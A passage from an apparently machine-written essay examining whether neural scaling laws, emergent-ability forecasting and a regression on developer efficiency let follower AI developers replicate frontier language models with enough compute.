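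A scaling law normally describes one family of models. *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) defines a family as models that share an architecture and a source of training text, and differ only in size and in how much text they are trained on. When a developer changes the architecture, the old constants no longer apply, and sometimes the formula doesn't either.

Mixture-of-experts models are the most important example. Hoffmann's formula uses one number for model size, but these models have both a total number of parameters and a number active for each token. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) first fitted a law that used only total parameters and the amount of training text, and its predictions were off by 0.018 on average. Adding the active parameters reduced the error to 0.0125.

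*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) added terms to the scaling law for sparsity, which is higher when a smaller share of the network is active. The resulting law predicted the loss of larger models not used in the fit to within half a percent. At each of five compute budgets, greater sparsity lowered the best achievable loss, and the best design had more total parameters but fewer active ones.

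*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicted that a well-designed mixture-of-experts model would need less than a seventh of the compute of a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The Ling developers then trained one of each on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model finished with the lower loss, though it used 0.85 billion parameters per token and the dense model used 6.1 billion. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes how the developers based their scaling laws on over 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters, and used those laws to design a series of models with up to a trillion parameters.

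Most improvements of this kind save a roughly constant share of compute, so the curve moves down without becoming steeper. Some researchers think changing the architecture can also improve the exponent. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) made their models deeper partway through training. At 10²⁰ operations, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to reach the same loss. At 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, eight times the largest run in their fit, it needed 1.8 times as much. Their model's loss at that scale matched their prediction.

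They project that the advantage will reach 2.7 times at 10²⁵ operations, but that is more than 8,000 times the compute of their largest run. If they are right, it matters to followers whether a secret saves a constant share of compute or improves the scaling exponent. A follower without the first kind of secret needs the same multiple of the leader's compute at every scale, while for the second kind that multiple grows as models grow.

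Older results seem to show that exponents hardly change, but studies that leave out a loss floor may agree with each other more than the underlying curves do. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed published laws and found that nearly all gave an exponent of about 0.05 for loss against compute when researchers fitted a pure power law with no floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) showed that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

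### When new text runs out

Hoffmann's formula assumes that every training token is new. By its rule, larger training runs need more text, but compute is growing much faster than the supply of good text. For a developer limited to GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.949 even with an infinitely large model, well above the floor of 1.817 with unlimited data.

One remedy is to train on the same text several times, with each pass called an epoch. A second epoch helps less than new text would, and after many epochs a model starts to overfit, meaning it learns details of its training text that don't help with other text. Its loss on new text then stops falling and may rise.

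In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a scaling law in which repeated tokens count for less than new ones. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) instead added an overfitting penalty to the formula. Under their law, repeating data eventually harms the model, and at that point a developer should use the remaining compute to train a larger model. They also found that strong weight decay, which pulls the model's weights towards zero during training, reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

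*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how low the loss can go when text is fixed and compute is unlimited. The usual approach of adding epochs and parameters eventually caused overfitting. The best weight decay was 30 times the standard amount, and combining the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. With all these methods, the researchers could match their baseline with 5.17 times less text.

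In the refitted Chinchilla formula, having 5.17 times as much text cuts the text penalty by about 45%. For the developer with GPT-3's text and an infinitely large model, that would lower the loss from 1.949 to about 1.89. But Kim and colleagues measured the 5.17-fold gain with 200 million tokens, and GPT-3 had 1,500 times as many. Their prediction that the gain will persist with more text is again an extrapolation, based on their own scaling laws.

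Later studies disagree about how well anyone can predict the effects of repetition. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters, then predicted the loss of models up to 20 times larger, trained for up to 64 epochs. The typical error was about 8%, far too much for planning an expensive run, though the paper presents the result as a success. *InfoLaw* (2026) did much better with a law that also accounts for the quality of the text. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, its average error was 0.15% and its largest was 0.96%.

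Training for many epochs also takes time, which more money can't always reduce. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that reaching the lowest loss can require so many sequential updates that a developer with a deadline could not finish them in time. Its experiments used dense models, and it warns that mixture-of-experts models may well behave differently.

The shortage of text thus weakens the claim that a richer developer can always reach a lower loss. It doesn't protect the leader from followers, though, because the leader runs out of text first. A follower can match the loss the leader reached last year with only as much text as the leader used then.

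### The curve for reinforcement learning

Developers can also spend compute on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores its answers, and training makes the successful answers more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for this stage as for pretraining, but that the amount was rising fast. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

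Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) looking for a scaling law. They mostly trained a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Their measure was the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training. They fitted this formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

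A model with a starting pass rate of 0.25, a ceiling of 0.61, M at 5,000 GPU-hours and B at 1 would reach 0.43 after 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.58 after 50,000 and just under 0.61 after 500,000. The first tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points, and the second adds three.

A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so a pure power law would not fit. Khatri and colleagues also found that their S-shaped curve gave more stable fits. Near the ceiling, the curve resembles a power law with a floor, since the remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/C^B. The more important difference is that the ceiling in reinforcement learning depends partly on the developer's method, whereas the floor in pretraining comes from the text and no method can go below it. For example, computing the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

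A follower with plenty of chips but a poor method could therefore reach that method's ceiling and stop improving. It might not foresee this, because some methods that look better in short runs turn out worse in long ones. Khatri and colleagues address this by fitting the curve early in a run and estimating the ceiling from it. Many other choices, such as the order of the problems, mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

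Their longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours and closely followed a curve fitted to the first 50,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. These forecasts extrapolated compute by a factor of two or three, while OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated it by a factor of 10,000.

Pretraining still matters during reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

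Other developers have instead fitted a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Meta reported that training scores for its model Muse Spark rose in this way. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws on a 14-billion-parameter model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, where the two were often almost indistinguishable, and then trained the model for another 150 steps.

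The straight line did better for a model trained on mathematics alone. When the training also included coding problems, the gains levelled off and the S-shaped curve did better. Both laws predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning. A straight line must eventually fail because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, but a developer who sees only the early part of a run may not be able to tell which curve the run is following.

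### Did pretraining stall?

The idea that pretraining had stalled was based largely on two OpenAI models. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 as its largest model so far, and many users found the improvement disappointing. GPT-5 followed that August, and outside analysts estimated that it took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Sceptics took this as a sign that a leading developer no longer thought larger pretraining runs were worth the money.

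OpenAI did not publish the loss of either model, so neither case shows that loss deviated from the scaling curve. The scaling laws also predict disappointing returns. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calculates from Kaplan's exponents that doubling a model's parameters lowers its loss by only about 5%. A developer can therefore decide that a larger model would cost too much even if loss is falling exactly as the laws predict.

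Reinforcement learning also gave developers a cheaper way to improve their models. At the ratio Khatri and colleagues give for R1-Zero, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises total compute by only a third, while ten times as much pretraining raises it almost tenfold. A developer could therefore choose a smaller pretraining run simply because reinforcement learning offered more improvement per dollar at the time. This cost advantage is temporary, because reinforcement learning also becomes expensive once developers have scaled it up a few times.

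The main evidence against the sceptics' view comes from the larger models of 2026, such as Claude Mythos Preview from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic tracks its models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its earlier models formed a clear trend over time, and Mythos Preview, which is larger than Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, scored above that trend. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the jump to the model's size and the time since its predecessors. He thinks the real change was that Anthropic had found a way to make such a large model useful.

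The analyst Ramez Naam attributed the same result to Anthropic moving from well behind OpenAI to slightly ahead, and argued that the field as a whole had not sped up. Mowshowitz replied that comparing Claude models with each other makes more sense, since they have the same weaknesses on the index.

Mythos Preview gives some evidence that a larger model can be worth its price. It scored 86.9% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, against 83.7% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's tokens cost five times as much, but it needed about a fifth as many, so the test cost about the same. These are prices to users, however, and don't show whether Anthropic will recover the cost of training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because Anthropic also credits a research advance that it has not made public.

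Pretraining can still produce better models, it seems, but nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether the largest runs still follow the scaling laws. If more compute had stopped producing better models, EleutherAI's conclusion would be stronger, because the leaders' larger budgets would gain them little and followers would catch up sooner.

### Why the laws arise

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of when their laws would hold. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues offer a partial one in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026). It covers the case in which only text limits a model, and it predicts the exponent from two properties of the text.

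The argument starts with how far back a model can look for useful clues. Tokens that are close together are strongly related, and the relation weakens with the distance n between them, in proportion to 1/n^β. A model learns these relations from a limited sample of P tokens, which contains random noise of about 1/√P. It can detect a relation only if the relation is stronger than the noise, so its reach is the distance at which the two are equal:

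1/n^β = 1/√P, which gives n = P^(1/(2β))

Uncertainty about the next token, above its floor, falls in proportion to 1/n^γ, where n is the number of preceding tokens used to predict it. Substituting the model's reach for n gives a reducible loss proportional to 1/P^(γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 and β as 0.88 in TinyStories, a collection of machine-written short stories. This gives an exponent of 0.185, so ten times as much text should remove about 35% of the reducible loss. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141, which corresponds to a reduction of about 28%. They then trained small transformers on both collections, and the loss fell at about the predicted rates. They had to use trained models to estimate γ, so the prediction doesn't come from the text alone, but models with different architectures gave similar values.

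Barkeshli and colleagues showed that a scaling law can arise without the power laws in language from which this theory derives it. They built a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, in which neither the links nor the paths followed a power law. They generated sequences by moving from point to point at random, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point. The loss still fell as a power law with both model size and the amount of training data.

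The two results are compatible, because power laws in language may explain the exponents for language models even if other kinds of data produce scaling laws in another way. But the second result means that a good power-law fit is not evidence for any particular explanation, so it gives no assurance that the curve will continue.

Neither theory guarantees that a law will hold at the frontier. In Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments, the models used only the previous few tens of tokens, while frontier models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. In the Wikipedia text, the relation between tokens weakens with distance at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another rate beyond that. Cagnetta and colleagues used the first rate, so if the theory is right, the exponent should change once a model has enough text to use tokens further back.

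Barkeshli and colleagues found a similar problem in DeepMind's data. Hoffmann's formula has a single exponent for training text, but when they fitted each model size separately, the exponent mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. They recommend replacing the formula with a small neural network, which had about half the error on runs left out of the fit. However, they chose those runs at random from the same set, so the test shows only that the network predicts well within the range of existing runs. A frontier developer needs to predict a run larger than any of them.

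## Does a predictable loss mean a predictable capability?

EleutherAI's second premise, that lower loss brings capability, needs separate evidence. Loss is an average over every kind of text, but a developer trying to catch up with a rival cares about particular skills, such as writing software or solving mathematics problems. Each skill affects so few of the tokens that it can improve abruptly while the average loss declines smoothly. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how often this happens and whether it can be predicted.

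### Smooth loss and sudden skills

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that models with lower loss do better on average across many tasks, but that performance on a specific task can change suddenly. They compared this to the weather, since a single day is much harder to forecast than the average for a season. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%. DeepMind's Gopher family behaved similarly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Its models below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the 280-billion model scored 60%.

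A developer can expect a larger model to be better on average, which may be all an investor needs to know. Ganguli and colleagues thought this made large training runs a safer investment. But even after training, the developer may not know everything the model can do, because users can type anything and a skill may go unnoticed until someone asks for it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found ways to make it discuss any topic.

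Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of emergent abilities. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Typically, scores stay close to chance up to some scale and then rise well above chance.

| Ability | Model in which it appeared | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
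|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from written-out reasoning on maths word problems | LaMDA (Google) | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering trick questions truthfully | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Judging a word's meaning in context | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

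Wei and colleagues warned that these thresholds are not fixed; better training data, for example, might lower them. On an arithmetic test that included three-digit sums, GPT-3's scores began to rise sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations and LaMDA's at about 10²³, so LaMDA's developer needed roughly five times as much compute as GPT-3's.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

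accuracy = p^L

The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token, so p = e^(−loss). In the invented example in the table below, the answer is ten tokens long, and the loss on its tokens halves with every tenfold increase in training compute.

| Relative compute | Loss per answer token | Chance that a given token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
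|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The model improves steadily as compute grows, getting fewer tokens wrong, but the success rate in the last column stays near zero for the first hundredfold increase and then climbs to 61%. A short test would not detect the early progress, because a model with a 0.03% chance of success gets only about one question in 3,000 right.

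Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full credit if the right option gets the highest probability and none otherwise. On tasks where LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

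The same arithmetic shows why a small gap in overall loss is a poor guide to the gap on a particular task. Under Kaplan's law, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has a 12% higher loss. If the same gap held for the answer tokens, the follower would score 57% where the leader in the last row scores 61%. But a sum has only one right answer, so the loss on its answer tokens can approach zero and can fall much faster than the average loss over all text. In the invented example, the follower scores 37%.

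### What the critique leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was improving even in small models whose scores were close to random. But they could not predict from the loss at what scale the scores would rise sharply. They also pointed out that scores jump on classification tasks, where the lack of partial credit for a long answer cannot be the cause.

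*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the critique on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam. It compared ordinary accuracy with two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability of the correct choice. All three improved markedly only after pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks, including modular arithmetic, on which jumps still appear under a different measure. It also questions the statistic that Schaeffer and his co-authors used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. For four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the statistic would fall below their threshold, although the last step looks very much like a jump.

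Chance may also affect which capabilities a model acquires. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) took models that had learned addition from different random starting points and compared their performance on sums of lengths not seen in training. The results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. In such cases, two runs with the same recipe can produce models with different skills, so the result of one run is weak evidence about the next.

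*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of these abilities as still contested. The critique explains many of the jumps, particularly in arithmetic. It is less useful for forecasting a skill before paying for the training run, because the forecaster must first find the smooth measure and then convert it into the score that matters. Users often need the whole answer to be right, since a program with one wrong token may not run.

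### Forecasting a score

Researchers who forecast benchmark scores often fit an S-shaped curve, as Khatri and colleagues did for reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same number. If that number is four, accuracy that starts at 2% rises to 8%, 25%, 57% and 84% over four tenfold increases. Someone who tested only two or three models across that range would probably report a jump.

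Such a curve describes only one developer's models, because other developers' models turn compute into skill at different rates. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided this problem by replacing compute with a measure of general ability. They gathered the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families and found that models good at one test tended to be good at the others. Three combined scores captured about 97% of the variation, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. Within each family, this first score rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. They then fitted S-curves relating the combined scores to performance on harder tasks.

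In their standard test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, then checked them on 30 stronger models. The curves closely predicted performance on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and were far more accurate than curves based on compute. Ruan and colleagues also registered their forecasts in May 2024 and found that they remained accurate four months later for 20 newer models, including Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

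A curve fitted only to weaker models could even predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. The prediction required GPT-4's scores on simpler tests, but not its training compute. The result therefore shows that skills are correlated in models that already exist. To forecast a model nobody has trained, a developer must also extrapolate how general ability changes with compute in its own model family.

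Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, forecast performance directly from compute, on problems where the model has to write its own solution. They used Pythia, an open family of models from EleutherAI with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and two sets of mathematics problems. Their measure was the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and their law has the same shape as a loss law with a floor:

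−log(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

Here C is training compute, and the other three constants depend on k. On grade-school word problems, the law reliably forecast the pass rate of the model trained with the most compute only if the fit included a model with at least a hundredth of that compute. OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated much further. Even when the fit included such a model, the predicted logarithm of the pass rate was off by about 10% when k was 1 or 100, so a predicted pass rate of 10% could mean an actual rate anywhere from 8% to 13%.

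With one attempt per problem, the fitted floor E₀ was about 2. Taken literally, no amount of compute would let models trained with Pythia's recipe solve more than e^(−2), or 14%, of the problems on the first try. Better-trained models have easily exceeded 14%, so a ceiling fitted to one developer's models can be badly wrong for another's. The floor vanished at about 100 attempts on these problems, but on competition mathematics it stayed above zero even at 10,000.

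Schaeffer, Levi and their colleagues also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability a model gives to a reference solution. On the word problems, the constants of this law were stable even when the researchers used models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target, though the forecasts were no more accurate overall. They could run these tests only on Pythia, because other model families had too few saved checkpoints or their developers had not disclosed how many tokens each model was trained on.

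*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed formulas with a small neural network trained on the records of 144 training runs, covering models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network uses a new model's test scores from the first 20% of its training, and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens of held-out text, to predict its scores for the rest of the run. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. S-shaped logistic laws, which predict each score from average loss, had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true future loss.

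The logistic laws did worst on unfamiliar kinds of model, with errors about four times as large as on new runs of familiar ones. The neural network did better on these, including on models of up to 12 billion parameters. It also picked the better of two training runs 76.6% of the time, against 63.7% for the logistic laws. About nine-tenths of its reduction in error came from using the earlier scores and dropping the fixed formula, and a tenth from the token probabilities.

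An error of two points was easier to achieve in this study because the models were small and their scores on some tests barely varied. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training records gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the network cut the error from 6.6 points to 0.5. The study covers only classification tasks, and the method needs data from the first fifth of a training run, so it cannot help a developer decide whether to start one.

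### Tasks that follow no simple curve

Forecasting methods look better when researchers test them on tasks where scores improve smoothly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common such tasks are by checking whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. Scores on only 18 tasks (39%) did. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to read, or jumped.

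The text used to measure loss also mattered. Researchers comparing models trained on different data have to measure loss on the same text, and there is no obvious choice. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, training on RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4, and training on C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code.

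They then compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. Scores on three of the tasks followed different patterns in the two studies. On a common-sense test, for example, scores followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in the other. The study with the uneven scores had offered fewer answer choices and differed in other ways.

The share of skills that can be forecast may be higher than 39%. Tasks with a sudden but smooth S-shaped rise counted as irregular, although Ruan and colleagues predicted several of them. Some tasks may also look irregular because the models tested were too similar. BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in one of the two studies, where the models covered a narrow range of loss, but a clear trend in the other. Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques might solve the problem, and that they describe only current practice. Still, a developer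 cannot assume that a particular skill will follow the curve, and has to check each one.

### What a follower knows that a pioneer does not

The first developer to train a model at a new scale has to decide whether a failure is due to the model's design or to too little compute. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the test of word meaning in the table above. OpenAI's researchers suspected the design, because GPT-3 reads text in only one direction, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google later trained PaLM, which also reads in one direction, with about eight times GPT-3's compute, and it beat chance. OpenAI's researchers couldn't have known in 2020 that a larger run would be enough.

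A follower who sees PaLM's result knows that a one-directional transformer can do the task and roughly what model size was enough. This supports EleutherAI's remark that the only secret of GPT-3 was that it was possible. A follower can also keep going after disappointing small runs, when a pioneer might reasonably stop.

Even if the leader hides its training compute, a follower can estimate how much compute it would need to match the leader's model. Ruan and colleagues express any model's ability as the amount of compute that a chosen family of models would need to match it. A follower can use its own models as that family, provided it can test the leader's model or trust its published scores. Suppose the follower's runs of 10²² and 10²³ operations score 1.0 and 1.6 on a combined measure of ability, and the leader's model scores 2.8. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.6, so the follower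 needs two more increases, which means a run of 10²⁵ operations. If the true gain per tenfold increase is 0.5, it needs 2.5 × 10²⁵.

A firm or state that can pay for frontier runs might tolerate an error of that size. But the calculation works only for skills the leader has revealed, and it assumes that the follower's results will stay on a straight line as compute grows another hundredfold. It also predicts general ability better than any particular skill, which may depend on data the follower does not have.

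Undisclosed data is a harder problem because the same loss doesn't guarantee the same skills when pretraining data differs. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 finding that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their sizes, architectures and tokenisers differ. A follower with different data can match the leader's loss on some common text and still lack the skill it wanted. It then faces some of the pioneer's uncertainty, because it knows the skill is possible but not whether its own data can produce it.

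Undisclosed post-training causes a similar problem, because even a follower who guesses the right technique may wrongly reject it after testing it on a small model. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, fine-tuning on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at about 68 billion. Other techniques are easier to test. Ruan and colleagues used small models to predict the gain that stronger models would get from writing out their reasoning before answering.

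The leader's scores reflect both pretraining and post-training, and an outsider cannot easily separate the two effects. A follower with weaker post-training will therefore tend to overestimate the pretraining compute it needs to match those scores, and may pay for a much larger run when better post-training would have been enough.

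## Does the same compute give every developer the same capability?

EleutherAI's premise is that money can buy whatever a follower lacks. Compute is for sale, so the premise is most likely to hold if developers differ mainly in compute. If the leaders also have methods or data that others lack, a follower could pay for an equally large training run and still get a weaker model.

Developers get different results from the same compute. Willison reports that Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 11 times as many GPU-hours to train as DeepSeek's V3, which came out five months later and looked at least as good. Replication depends on how large such differences are among the leading firms, and how long a firm can keep an advantage to itself.

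### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure these differences across the whole field. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They estimated training compute as six operations per parameter per token, then fitted this formula:

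ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is the score after a correction for guessing, and C is training compute. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The odds are 1 for a score of 50% and 4 for a score of 80%. Ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2 and raises a score from 50% to 69%.

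The period effect captures shared progress, meaning improvements that help every developer's later models. The developer effect is what one firm's models have in common after accounting for compute and date. This effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, could come from better data, fine-tuning or engineering. The remainder is specific to each model.

To compare these effects with compute, Mertens and colleagues ask how much extra compute would raise the score by the same amount. Multiplying compute by M adds 0.789 × log₁₀(M) to the log-odds. Setting this equal to the effect gives

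M = 10^(effect/0.789)

The period effect for the last nine months of the data, relative to the first year, is 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is 7.5. Shared progress over about two years therefore had the same effect as 7.5 times the compute. By the same calculation, Microsoft's developer effect of 1.407 is equivalent to about 60 times the compute.

The table below gives the factors for all ten major developers. The last column is a rough 95% range calculated from the published standard errors, treating 0.789 as exact.

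| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Compute factor | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | about 60 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | about 60 | 37 to 99 |
| 01-AI (China) | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 | 2 to 22 |
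| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2 | 0.6 to 8 |

Mertens and colleagues report that developers differ by a factor of up to 61, but this compares the best of them with a group of small developers, many of them non-profits. The largest gap between two firms in the table is about 27. Some of the advantage may come from compute that the formula doesn't count. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models as a possible ingredient of the "secret sauce", and a small model that learns from a larger one's outputs benefits from the compute used to train the larger one.

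At the frontier, these advantages looked small beside the growth in compute. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in the first period of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77% of the first model's score and 88% of the second's. Their headline finding that 80–90% of frontier performance comes from compute is based on these two figures. By their estimates, GPT-4.5 used 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2. That alone would have raised the log-odds by 2.9, more than the actual rise of 2.5.

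Methods mattered more away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores and developer effects explained 14%, while almost half remained unexplained. Even within one major firm, models near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. The smallest amount of compute any major developer used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, with shared progress and developer effects contributing about equally.

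Mertens and colleagues conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. This supports EleutherAI's premise, but the conclusion rests partly on an assumption in the paper's formula that every secret is worth a fixed multiple of compute. Under that assumption, a follower with enough money can always make up for not knowing a secret by buying more compute. Khatri and colleagues' work on reinforcement learning suggests that this isn't true of some secrets, because a poor reinforcement learning method limits performance no matter how much compute is added.

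A secret method could also help more at larger scales. If new methods favoured larger runs, the effect of compute would grow over time. Mertens and colleagues checked for this and estimated an effect about a quarter higher in the last period than in the first, but the uncertainty was larger than the difference, so the check is weak evidence either way.

### How far to trust the figures for the leaders

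The finding about frontier performance depends on two models, and the first, Llama 2 70B, was not really at the frontier. It had the best score in the data for its period, but GPT-4 had already come out. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives Llama 2 70B a combined score of 39.9 on four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, against 75.7 for OpenAI's cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. Starting from a model so far behind the leaders exaggerates how much compute grew at the frontier.

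The figure for GPT-4.5 has a different problem. OpenAI has not published the model's size or training data, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates for both that the analyst Alan D. Thompson (not the co-author) published on the website LifeArchitect. From these they calculated a training compute of 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10²⁷, operations.

OpenAI probably did not have the chips for such a run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At full speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 10²⁰ operations per second, according to the LessWrong post *How to update if pre-training is dead*. In 165 days they would perform 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, about a third of the study's figure.

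Real training runs operate well below full speed. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates that DeepSeek V3's run reached 23% of it. If GPT-4.5's run reached a third, it used between 1.0 × 10²⁶ and 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations. With this range and the same slope, compute would account for roughly 65% to 85% of the rise in log-odds between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. Compute would still have the largest share, but methods could account for much more of the rise than if the run had reached full speed. An overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute would also explain why the results make it look unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model.

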